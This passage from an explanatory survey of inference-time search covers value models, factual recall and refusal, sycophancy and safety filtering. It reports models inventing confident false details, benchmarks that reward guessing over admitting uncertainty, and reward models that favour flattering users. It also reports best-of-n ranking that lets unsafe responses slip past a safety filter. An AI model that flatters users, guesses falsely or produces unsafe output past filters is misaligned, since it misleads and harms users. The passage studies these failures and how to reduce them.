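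The value model caused most of the search failures. For each problem the search failed to solve, the researchers completed the partial solutions several times to see which could still lead to the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failures, the language model had written a promising partial solution at some step, but the value model had ranked all such solutions too low for the search to keep them. Repeated sampling cannot lose a good solution this way, because it discards nothing before the end.

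The scorers did worse on unfamiliar problems. The deficit at 32 solutions grew from 24 to 33 points when neither the model nor the value model had trained on level 5 problems. Choosing which partial solutions to keep at random, with better odds for higher scores, raised the chance of keeping a promising one by up to 12 percentage points, but Yu and colleagues tested this on individual selection steps and not on whole searches. They did not try larger scorers or more training data, either of which might reduce the deficit. Coverage also doesn't measure how well a method picks its final answer, so a user who wants one answer from a small compute budget may still be better off with guided search.

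### How small errors build up

If at each step a scorer has a 1% chance of discarding every good path, a good path survives 100 steps only 37% of the time. Errors too small to discard anything can also build up. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues study this buildup in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025), where the goal is to reproduce a whole distribution of good answers instead of finding one.

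For a right-or-wrong task, the ideal score for a partial answer is the probability that the model would go on to finish it correctly. If the software chooses each token with probability proportional to the model's probability times the score of the resulting partial answer, it reproduces the model's own distribution of correct answers exactly. With a learned score, the match is only approximate, and the error grows with length. In one example, a model writes a, b or c with equal probability, and an answer is good if it contains no c. Suppose the scorer is perfect except that it overrates any partial answer ending in a by 10%. Step-by-step guidance then still avoids c, but it picks a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 10,000 steps, this bias makes the distribution of answers badly wrong. They contain about 5,238 a's on average, but fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's own correct answers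 would contain more than 5,200.

In another example, the scorer reacts one step late. The model writes 0s and 1s with equal probability, and answers with more 1s are better. The late score is the same for both choices of the next token, so using it to choose between them works no better than plain sampling. The score does reflect the previous token, but a search can use that information only if it can go back and change that token.

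The VGB algorithm can delete tokens as well as add them. It treats partial answers as points on a branching tree and moves between them at random. Half the time it stays where it is. Otherwise it either adds a token, with a weight equal to the model's probability for that token times the score of the extended answer, or deletes the last token, with a weight equal to the current score. In the late-scorer example, when it moves, it goes forward 59% of the time after a 1 and backward 65% of the time after a 0. VGB therefore tends to remove bad tokens even though the scorer detects them late.

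The guarantee assumes that the software can score finished answers exactly and that the score of every partial answer is within a constant factor of the ideal one. Under these assumptions, the distribution of VGB's finished answers approaches the correct one as the walk gets longer, however long the answers are. This requires exact final scores, which a test suite with no false positives could supply but a reward model for essays could not.

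Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker result that does not require exact final scores and limits the scorer's error only on average over good answers. The limit applies to the average ratio of learned to ideal scores, and of ideal to learned. Under these conditions, VGB gives most good answers a reasonable share of probability, and a method such as best-of-n must then make the final choice. A small mean squared error, which Huang and colleagues use for complete answers, is not enough for any efficient algorithm in this setting.

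Backtracking is slow because the number of moves grows at least with the square of the answer's length, whereas ordinary generation takes one pass. The tests so far are small. When a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths better than forward-only guidance (an error of 70 against 92), but it had no clear advantage on the types of value in the test cases. On sequences of matching brackets, neither step-by-step best-of-n nor rejection sampling beat VGB's combination of accuracy and variety.

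### What caution can repair

Cautious selection works when the scorer ranks ordinary responses well and makes mistakes mainly among the highest-scoring ones. In the nonsense example, returning a random response from the top 5% removes nearly all the damage because the other responses in that group are good. Backtracking similarly lets the software recover from a misleading score on a partial answer, as long as later scores are informative.

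If the scorer is wrong about most candidates, caution helps much less. Suppose a reward model ranks all responses in reverse order of quality, as one that prefers flattery might do with a set of drafts that deserve criticism. Best-of-ten then has an average quality of 0.09, and the top 5% by score average 0.03. The best setting is the most cautious one, which ignores the scores and returns a random sample, with an average quality of 0.5. The search then adds nothing, and only a better scorer or model would improve the result.

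Caution can also make poor coverage worse, because a limit on how much more likely a response can become applies to good responses as well as bad ones. If a model writes an excellent answer once in 100,000 samples, choosing at random from the top 5% raises its chance to at most one in 5,000. Best-of-n with a perfect scorer and 300,000 samples would find it 95% of the time. With an imperfect scorer, drawing that many samples and taking the top score is unsafe, because an equally rare overrated response would turn up just as often.

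A developer can tell these cases apart by drawing many responses to each of a few hundred prompts and having people judge some of them. If the quality of the winning responses rises with n and then falls, a smaller n or a more cautious selection rule should help. If it falls from the start, the reward model is wrong about ordinary responses. If people find nothing good among the candidates, replacing the reward model would not help.

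## Factual errors

A model can fail to produce a correct candidate answer to a factual question for several reasons. In the student's question about the railway, the model may have stored nothing about the opening year. It may have stored the year but fail to produce it. Or it may guess a plausible year instead of expressing its uncertainty. These causes overlap, because a model that has stored nothing gives a false answer only if it guesses.

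If a model has stored nothing about a fact, sampling more answers only produces more guesses. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. A model that guesses evenly among 365 dates needs about 1,092 samples for a 95% chance of including the right one. Even then, the right date would appear no more often than the others, so choosing the most common answer would not identify it.

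If the model has stored the fact, sampling can work, provided the right answer is likely enough to appear in a practical number of samples. A different prompt or some reasoning may make it more likely. If the model is guessing, its sampled answers will often differ, and the software can then return "I don't know", which avoids a false answer but doesn't supply the true one.

### Answers that a thousand samples never contain

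In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that models had stored but did not express. They asked three small open models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B) roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They collected a greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers to each question from each model, and used another language model to grade them against the true answer.

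To look for unexpressed knowledge, the researchers used the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at its intermediate layers as it processes text. They trained a simple linear classifier to read the hidden state for a question and a proposed answer, and to estimate the probability that the answer was right. The training questions were separate from the test questions. For any way of scoring answers, they then defined the model's knowledge of a fact as

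K = the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer scores higher.

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 76%. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Scoring answers by the probability of generating them ranked three pairs correctly, asking Gemma whether each answer was true ranked five, and the classifier ranked all eight. "Volvo Buses" never appeared in the 1,000 samples, so the researchers had to add it.

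Across the three models, K was on average 40% higher with the classifier than with the best score based on output probabilities. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. On 9% of all questions, the classifier would have ranked the true answer first, but the model never generated it. The effect on accuracy, averaged over the three models, was as follows.

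| Method of answering | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Majority vote of the samples | 22.0% |
| Sample with the highest generation probability | 22.3% |
| Sample that the classifier ranks first | 23.7% |
| Classifier's choice, with the true answer added if missing | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

Choosing with the classifier gave a 12% relative gain over greedy decoding, or 2.5 percentage points, with a thousand times as many samples. A further 40% relative gain, or about 8 points, was unattainable because the model did not generate the answers that the classifier would have chosen. The last row shows a separate loss on about a fifth of the questions, where the samples included a right answer that the classifier failed to pick. *Inside-Out* suggests that many of these right answers were lucky guesses.

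The 9% figure is evidence of stored knowledge, but its strength depends on how many wrong answers were scored alongside the true one. With four wrong answers, random scoring would rank the true answer first one time in five. On the other hand, a better classifier might find knowledge that this one missed. The three models were also small and answered without reasoning first.

### Measuring storage without looking inside

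Hidden states are not available for most of the strongest commercial models, so Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) relied only on what models write in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions for each fact.

Their test for whether a model has stored a fact recreates the conditions in which the model probably first encountered it. The model receives the opening of a Wikipedia article, cut off just before the answer. For example, the text about the Scottish band Love and Money names three founding members and stops at "along with bassist", so the model has to supply the name Bobby Paterson. A second version gives the same text but ends with a question. The model answers each version eight times with thinking switched off, which makes it harder to work out an answer it has not stored. The fact counts as stored if more than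 half of the gradable answers to either version are right.

The recall test omits the article. Two questions ask for the bassist and two ask for the band, each phrased differently, and the model has to be right more than half the time on all four.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 25% to 33% of them (the paper's detailed results give 26% to 34%). With thinking, they still failed to recall 11% to 12%. For small models, failure to store facts mattered more. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with one billion parameters, had failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

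When the strongest models got rare facts wrong, it was mainly because they could not recall facts they had stored. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. But it could directly recall only 63% of the stored rare facts, compared with 85% of the popular ones. Questions that reversed the order of the original text were also harder. GPT-5 could directly answer 83% of questions in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Reverse questions were no harder when models could choose from four options, which suggests that the models had stored the facts but could not produce the answers unaided.

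Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions, because passing either of two storage tests is easier than passing all four recall tests. A model with an independent 95% chance of passing each recall test would pass all four only 81% of the time. The article's text may also help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts. Since Wikipedia covers fairly prominent subjects, the results may be too optimistic for more obscure facts, such as the opening year of a local railway.

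### Why thinking helps with recall

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had stored but could not recall directly, and less than 20% of the facts they had not stored. This makes recall a more likely explanation than deduction, especially since the questions did not need a chain of reasoning.

More varied answers cannot be the main reason thinking helps. If a model gives the same wrong answer eight times, more variety might produce one or two right answers, but not seven. Calderon and colleagues measured how many questions each model could answer at every level of consistency, from at least one right answer in eight to nearly all. For GPT-5, Gemini 3 and the other models trained to think, thinking raised the number at every level.

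By contrast, three Gemma 3 models that were only prompted to reason step by step were more likely to give at least one right answer but less likely to be right consistently, as the variety explanation predicts. The benefit to recall may therefore depend on training a model to think, though the model families differ in other ways too.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied what the reasoning text contributes. They drew 100 answers per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, with reasoning on and off. Reasoning consistently raised coverage, in some cases nearly doubling it at large sample sizes. Reasoning therefore produced correct answers that 100 samples without it had missed.

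Some of the benefit came from computation alone. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. This raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions, from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. Writing the sentence only once helped less, and results there got worse beyond about 2,048 tokens of filler.

Recalling related facts accounted for most of the remaining benefit. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without reasoning but the right one after listing the kings in order. The researchers then took the facts from its reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. It again answered correctly. When given meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

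A false fact in the reasoning can also lead the model to a wrong answer. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41% of answers were right when all the checkable facts in the reasoning were true, compared with 26% when at least one was false. Hard questions could cause errors in both the reasoning and the answer, but comparing different attempts at the same question still showed a difference, though a smaller one.

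This suggests selecting samples whose reasoning recalls facts and contains no false ones. Doing so would raise expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions, a set of questions built from templates. But the checker used web search to verify each fact, and a system with web search could usually look for the answer directly.

### When more thinking does not help

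In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with these results. They had 14 models answer three sets of factual questions with increasing amounts of reasoning and no access to outside sources. Accuracy did not rise consistently for most models. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed. On SimpleQA, the larger set from which SimpleQA-Verified comes, GPT-5 mini's rate of wrong answers rose by more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens.

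Most of the conflict disappears because this experiment lengthened reasoning that was already turned on. Zhao and colleagues also found large gains when they compared thinking with little or no thinking. GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 20.1% to 41.4% with an average of 477 reasoning tokens. A short stretch of reasoning may be enough for a model to recall most of the facts it can, leaving little to gain from reasoning longer.

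Longer reasoning made some models attempt more questions. When the open model gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer on SimpleQA, 95% of its new false answers were to questions it had previously declined. In one example, it first suggested that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and became fairly confident in the date, which was wrong.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on any method that only queries a fixed model. Suppose a question has m equally likely answers, and let I be the amount of information that the trained model carries about which one is right. Then

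chance of error ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log m.

For a birthday that the model has no information about, I is zero and m is 365, so the error rate must be at least 88% however long the model reasons. This bound is loose, since guessing would be wrong 99.7% of the time. The theorem covers facts that the model has not stored and does not establish how much computation is needed to recall a stored fact.

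Even turning thinking on can make a model get some questions wrong that it would otherwise answer correctly. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared answers with and without thinking on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. For Qwen3-8B, thinking corrected 11.7% of all answers but turned 7.5% from right to wrong, for a net gain of 4.2 percentage points. In one case, the model correctly said that Australia administers Christmas Island, then changed its answer to the United Kingdom after reasoning about British territories.

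The rate of reversals from right to wrong was similar across model sizes, ranging from 5.4% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 6.3% for the 32-billion-parameter one. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, because both modes sample their answers randomly. If a model is right half the time on a question in either mode, a quarter of paired attempts will go from right to wrong on average, even if thinking has no effect.

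The studies differ in what they changed and in what they counted:

| Study | Change in thinking | Models | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calderon and colleagues | Off to on | 13, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 | Mostly right on all four questions about a fact |
| *Thinking to Recall* | Off to on | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Qwen3-32B | At least one right answer in up to 100 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Less to more | 14, from small open models to GPT-5 | Right, wrong and declined answers |
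| Wang and colleagues | Off to on | Qwen3, from 1.7B to 32B | Answers that changed on each question |

Coverage counts a question as solved if one answer in a hundred is right, so it can rise even if thinking spoils some answers. A user who sees only one answer may get a spoiled one. On TriviaQA, always choosing the better of Qwen3-8B's answers with and without thinking would give 63.9% accuracy, compared with 56.4% if it always thinks. But a classifier trained to predict which questions needed thinking reached only 54.9%, so it was not easy to tell when to switch thinking on.

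### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace guessing to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. It can learn grammar and spelling from many examples because they follow patterns, but it cannot use other people's birthdays to predict one that the text never mentions.

The proportion of facts that appear only once in the training text can be used to estimate how many are missing from it. Alan Turing used this idea to estimate the chance that the next item drawn from a collection will be of a kind not seen before. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of further birthday questions would be about people whose birthdays are missing. A model that answers such questions as often as its training text does will have to guess.

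In a simplified setting, where each answer is random and unrelated to the others, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 log N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities are calibrated. For questions about birthdays, which have 364 possible wrong answers, the error rate is at least 18.9% if s = 20%, N is one billion and δ = 0. The bound applies to a model straight after pretraining. A model that always says "I don't know" can have a lower error rate because it is badly calibrated.

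Later training could teach the model to admit uncertainty, but common benchmarks discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

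They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is q, its expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. For a threshold of 50%, the penalty is one point, and for 90% it is nine. Adding this to established benchmarks would matter more than creating new tests of hallucination, they argue, because developers pay most attention to the established ones.

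Zhao and colleagues' SimpleQA results show how much the scoring rule matters. The last column subtracts one point for each wrong answer, and the arrows show the change from little or no thinking to thinking.

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Score per 100 questions with a one-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | −4.4 → +26.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | −67.4 → −18.5 |
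| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | −16.5 → −25.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | −14.5 → −20.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | −73.3 → −26.7 |

Thinking improved the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 and slightly reduced that of Qwen3-8B. With the penalty for wrong answers, thinking lowered the scores of the first two models and raised Qwen3-8B's. Under this scoring, every model except GPT-5 with thinking would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question.

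A peer-reviewed version of the argument appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The mathematics of the incentive is simple and hard to dispute. It is less clear how much of today's guessing the incentive explains, because that depends on how closely developers' training follows the benchmarks.

### Declining to answer

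OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the same research, points out that some questions have no available answer, so accuracy can never reach 100%. A model can still avoid false answers by declining to answer. This works whether the model has not stored the fact or cannot recall it, and it needs no outside source. But the model may also decline questions it would have answered correctly.

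The simplest method is to tell the model to answer only when sure, as Zhao and colleagues did with most of their models. Without that instruction, Qwen3-8B gave false answers to more than 90% of SimpleQA questions, compared with 30% in the table above. But the same instruction made GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 so cautious that they declined more than 80% of questions, and the researchers had to drop it for those two models.

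Majority voting over samples can help a model decline to answer. If 30% of the samples are "I don't know" and the rest are guesses spread over many false dates, "I don't know" is usually the most common answer.

Something like this may explain the results Zhao and colleagues got from a majority vote of 15 samples. GPT-5 mini's rate of false answers fell by 8 percentage points, while its accuracy on SimpleQA rose by only about one point. When the vote removed a false answer on SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini declined to answer instead in 74% of cases and Qwen3-8B in 97%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception on another benchmark, FACTS Parametric, where two thirds of the removed errors became right answers. Voting does not help the model decline if most samples give the same false date, as in the student's question about the railway.

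### Looking the answer up

Retrieval, in which software searches for documents and puts them in the prompt, can supply a fact whether or not the model has stored it. It also gives the model new information to reason about when it has extra computation. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find. With a search tool, more computation raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut false answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly twenty times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the false-answer rate by more than 10 percentage points.

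At the highest setting with search, the model still failed to answer 47% of the questions correctly, though it declined to answer most of those. Kalai and colleagues note that search does not remove the incentive to guess, because a benchmark that gives no credit for declining still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing useful. Search is also slower than recall, and Calderon and colleagues argue that models need to recall facts directly to write fluently and connect ideas from different areas.

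### Retraining for better recall

Further training can make stored facts easier to recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not by default reason as well as they can when recalling facts, and that telling them to think step by step improves their reasoning. The paper also finds that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on questions whose answers a program can check, can improve recall. That would make sense if most earlier RLVR training used mathematics and code, where the useful kind of reasoning is different.

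Wang and colleagues designed a training method, MARGO, to keep a model's thinking from turning right answers into wrong ones. For each training question, the model makes six attempts with thinking and two without. Each attempt earns 1 point if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong, with a small bonus for correct formatting. Training then makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

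Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, and that two of the six thinking attempts and both direct answers are right. The average over all eight is zero, so a wrong thinking attempt falls 1 point below it. Without the direct answers, the average would be −0.33 and a wrong attempt would fall only 0.67 below it. Including the direct answers therefore penalises harmful thinking more heavily. When thinking does better than answering directly, the comparison favours thinking.

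| Model and benchmark | Original model, thinking | Reinforcement learning, thinking only | MARGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, average of six benchmarks | 22.8% | 23.3% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, average of six benchmarks | 27.6% | 27.9% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, SimpleQA-Verified | 4.1% | 4.1% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, SimpleQA-Verified | 4.6% | 4.9% | 9.0% |

The gains are consistent but small, and the models still fail to answer most SimpleQA-Verified questions correctly. They may not have stored many of the facts, and practising recall cannot supply them. Training on the missing facts carries a risk. Kalai and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on new information first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it.

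MARGO's scoring also leaves the incentive to guess in place. "I don't know" loses 1 point, the same as a false answer, so a guess with any chance of being right is worth making. If declining scored 0, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer −1, the model would do best to answer only when it had more than a 50% chance of being right.

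## Sycophantic and unsafe answers

People often like sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, so a reward model trained on their choices can make it more common, as with the student's essay. False dates are different because nobody wants them, and a scorer that detects one will lower the answer's score. Unsafe answers cause a related problem. A developer can filter them out before ranking the rest, but the ranking may favour the few that the filter missed.

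### When ranking makes flattery more common

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* works out exactly how best-of-n changes the rate of any trait. The calculation uses a response's reward quantile, U, the same rank by score (from 0 to 1) that gave the bound on KL divergence. A response wins when the other n − 1 samples all score lower, which happens with probability Uⁿ⁻¹, and it could be any of the n draws. If ties are rare,

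new probability = n × Uⁿ⁻¹ × old probability.

With 16 samples, a response at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times as likely, and one at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

Let q be the share of the model's responses that flatter the user, m₁ the average of Uⁿ⁻¹ among those responses, and m₀ its average among the rest. After selection, the rate of flattery is

q × m₁ / (q × m₁ + (1 − q) × m₀),

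so it rises exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀.

Whether selection raises or lowers the rate of an undesirable behaviour can depend on n, because a larger n puts more weight on the very top scores. Suppose 30% of responses are flattering. With scorer A, the flattering responses fill the range from the 60th to the 90th percentile, and their rate after selection is 0.9ⁿ − 0.6ⁿ. With scorer B, most of them get the lowest scores, but the rest make up the top 1% of all responses, and the rate is 0.29ⁿ + 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

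| n | Flattery with scorer A | Flattery with scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 53% | 5% |
| 16 | 19% | 15% |
| 64 | 0.1% | 47% |
| 256 | practically none | 92% |

A developer who tested both scorers with four samples would choose B, which is much worse than the other with 64 samples. The paper gives an example of the same kind of reversal in reinforcement learning as training pushes harder towards high rewards.

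### Why reward models favour agreement

Reward models learn from pairs of responses, and only pairs that set an agreeing response against a correcting one can train them to favour agreement. If raters choose the agreeing response with probability P, the standard method models its score minus the correcting response's score as log(P / (1 − P)). With unlimited data and a reward model that fits the raters' choices perfectly, the average advantage for agreement is the average of this difference over all such pairs.

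Counting the raters' choices can therefore be misleading. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing responses each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Raters choose the agreeing response in 54% of pairs, but agreeing responses score 0.09 lower on average than corrections. Best-of-n could still increase agreement, because the bad responses lower the average without affecting the top scores.

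Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. The paper conjectures that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, but does not test this.

The researchers measured the bias with factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's earlier answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them with public reward models. The responses that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

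They then ran best-of-n on ordinary responses from a different model. Sycophancy rose with n on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. A developer who looked only at the average over all prompts could see sycophancy fall even as it rose on a third of them.

One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of any response that agrees with a user's false belief. The paper derives the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, but does not test it. It cites an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. The method requires a detector that recognises agreement even when a response only implies it. It also requires a way to determine whether the user's belief is false, because otherwise it will penalise agreement with users who are right.

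### The same samples with a different scorer

An early study from Anthropic found that best-of-n sampling could reduce some kinds of sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) sampled up to 32 responses per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 and ranked them with the reward model used to train Claude 2. They tested for three behaviours: praising an argument more when the user says they like it, changing a factual answer to match the user's guess, and repeating the user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

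Best-of-n made the model less likely to adopt a user's guess or repeat a user's mistake about a poem, but it did not reduce biased feedback. Reinforcement learning with the same reward model made the model repeat such mistakes more often. The training used a different mix of prompts, so the reward model alone does not determine the result.

Sharma and colleagues also changed the reward model's scoring without retraining it. Before each conversation to be scored, they inserted a user request for truthful answers and a reply from the assistant agreeing to give them. Ranking the same samples with these new scores consistently gave less sycophantic responses.

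A harder test used 266 common misconceptions. The researchers told the generating model to agree with the user, drew 4,096 responses per misconception and looked at which one each scorer chose. On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model chose a sycophantic response about 75% of the time. An ideal scorer that always preferred the truth would have done so about 25% of the time, because in those cases none of the 4,096 responses corrected the user. In about half of the hardest cases, therefore, the reward model chose a sycophantic response even though a truthful one was available.

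The reward model scored a persuasive sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored above the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45% of the time. Crowd workers, who could not look anything up, also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Collecting more ratings of the same kind may therefore not fix the reward model.

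### Filtering for safety, then ranking

Developers often use one model to filter out responses that look unsafe and a reward model to rank the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses how the two models' errors combine. The paper calls unsafe responses that pass the filter "contamination". If the reward model tends to score these responses highly, ranking makes them more likely to reach the user, which the paper calls "amplification".

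Their main result compares the top scores of safe and unsafe responses. For any score s, let a be the chance that a single sample is safe, passes the filter and scores above s. Let b be the chance that it is unsafe, passes and scores above s. The system certainly returns an unsafe response if no safe sample scores above s and at least one unsafe sample does, so

chance of an unsafe selection ≥ (1 − a)ⁿ − (1 − a − b)ⁿ.

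Suppose 1% of all samples are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe response can. The chance of selecting an unsafe response from n samples is then at least 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 samples and 99% for 500.

Unsafe responses don't have to outscore every safe one. The chance of selecting an unsafe response approaches 100% as n grows if the score threshold s can rise with n so that the expected number of safe samples above s shrinks to zero while the expected number of unsafe samples above s grows without limit. Wachi and colleagues describe this as the unsafe responses' scores having the heavier tail.

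How soon this matters depends on how common unsafe responses are and how the scores are distributed. Suppose every response passes the filter and one in a thousand is unsafe. Suppose also that the share scoring above s falls as e⁻²ˢ among safe responses and more slowly, as e⁻ˢ, among unsafe ones.

| n | Unsafe selections |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 55% |

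The theorem guarantees that the rate eventually reaches 100%, but a chat system that draws 16 responses would stay far below that. In the earlier example, where 1% of samples were unsafe and outscored everything else, a hundred samples were enough to make unsafe answers common.

High average accuracy does not prevent unsafe selections. Wachi and colleagues construct a case in which the average errors of both the filter and the reward model shrink towards zero as unsafe responses become rarer, yet enough samples still make an unsafe selection almost certain. If one response in 10,000 is unsafe, passes the filter and gets the top score, about 30,000 samples give a 95% chance of returning such a response. Best-of-n selects overrated nonsense by the same mechanism, but here the response has also passed a safety check.

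Cautious selection limits amplification. Let κ be the share of unsafe responses among those that pass the filter, and let C measure how strongly the selection rule concentrates on particular responses, with C = 1 for a random choice. Then, whatever the number of samples,

chance of an unsafe selection ≤ κ + √((C − 1) × κ × (1 − κ)).

With κ = 1% and C = 2, the limit is about 11%. Choosing at random lowers it to 1%. Going reliably below that requires a better filter, because a cautious rule cannot identify the responses that the filter wrongly accepted.

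### An experiment with two reward models

Wachi and colleagues tested this on 714 harmful or adversarial prompts, with 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, filtered the responses, and a reward model called Beaver ranked them. A separate classifier, from the HarmBench safety benchmark, labelled the returned responses as safe or unsafe. The researchers then replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and kept everything else the same.

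The search can select an unsafe response because no safe response passed the filter, or because the unsafe one outranked the safe ones. The table separates these two causes. Its percentages exclude prompts where no response passed the filter, and the rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Cause of the unsafe selection | One sample | 256 samples, Beaver | 256 samples, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
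| No safe response passed | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Outranked the safe responses | – | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| Total | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

Sampling helped because a safe response was nearly always available among 256 samples. Ranking the samples with Beaver more than cancelled this benefit, while ranking them with Skywork kept part of it. As n grew, Beaver's score rose, but GPT-5 mini's quality ratings, which accounted for safety, got worse.

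When Beaver was used to rank responses, a cautious selection rule kept the unsafe rate closer to that of a random choice. With Skywork, the rule's unsafe rate was 8.7%, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-n, because it lost some of the benefit of a good ranking. The Skywork results apply only up to 256 samples, since a few overrated unsafe responses could still appear in a larger search.

With a different filter, Google's ShieldGemma, and Beaver as the scorer, the share of selected responses that were unsafe rose from 12.1% with one sample to 14.8% with 256. This comparison understates the increase because it leaves out prompts where the filter rejected every sample, which happened on 14.2% of prompts with one sample and only 1.3% with 256. If those prompts are counted as safe refusals, the share of all prompts that led to an unsafe response rose from about 10.4% to 14.6%.

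The prompts were chosen to provoke unsafe answers, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary conversations. The safety classifier also makes mistakes. The comparison between reward models is stronger evidence than the absolute rates, because both models ranked the same responses.

### Putting a price on harm

A filter makes a yes-or-no decision, after which the reward model ignores any remaining doubt about safety. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, instead rank responses by

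helpfulness score − λ × harm score,

where λ sets how much helpfulness the system will give up to reduce harm. The developer decides on a limit for the average harm score and uses a set of sample prompts to find the smallest λ that meets it. Raising λ never increases the average harm in the idealised policy behind the method, so a simple binary search works. The researchers used 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each, and added a safety margin to λ in case the real prompts turned out to be different.

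Their results for Llama-3.2-3B show both the benefit and the limit of this approach. Lower harm scores mean safer responses.

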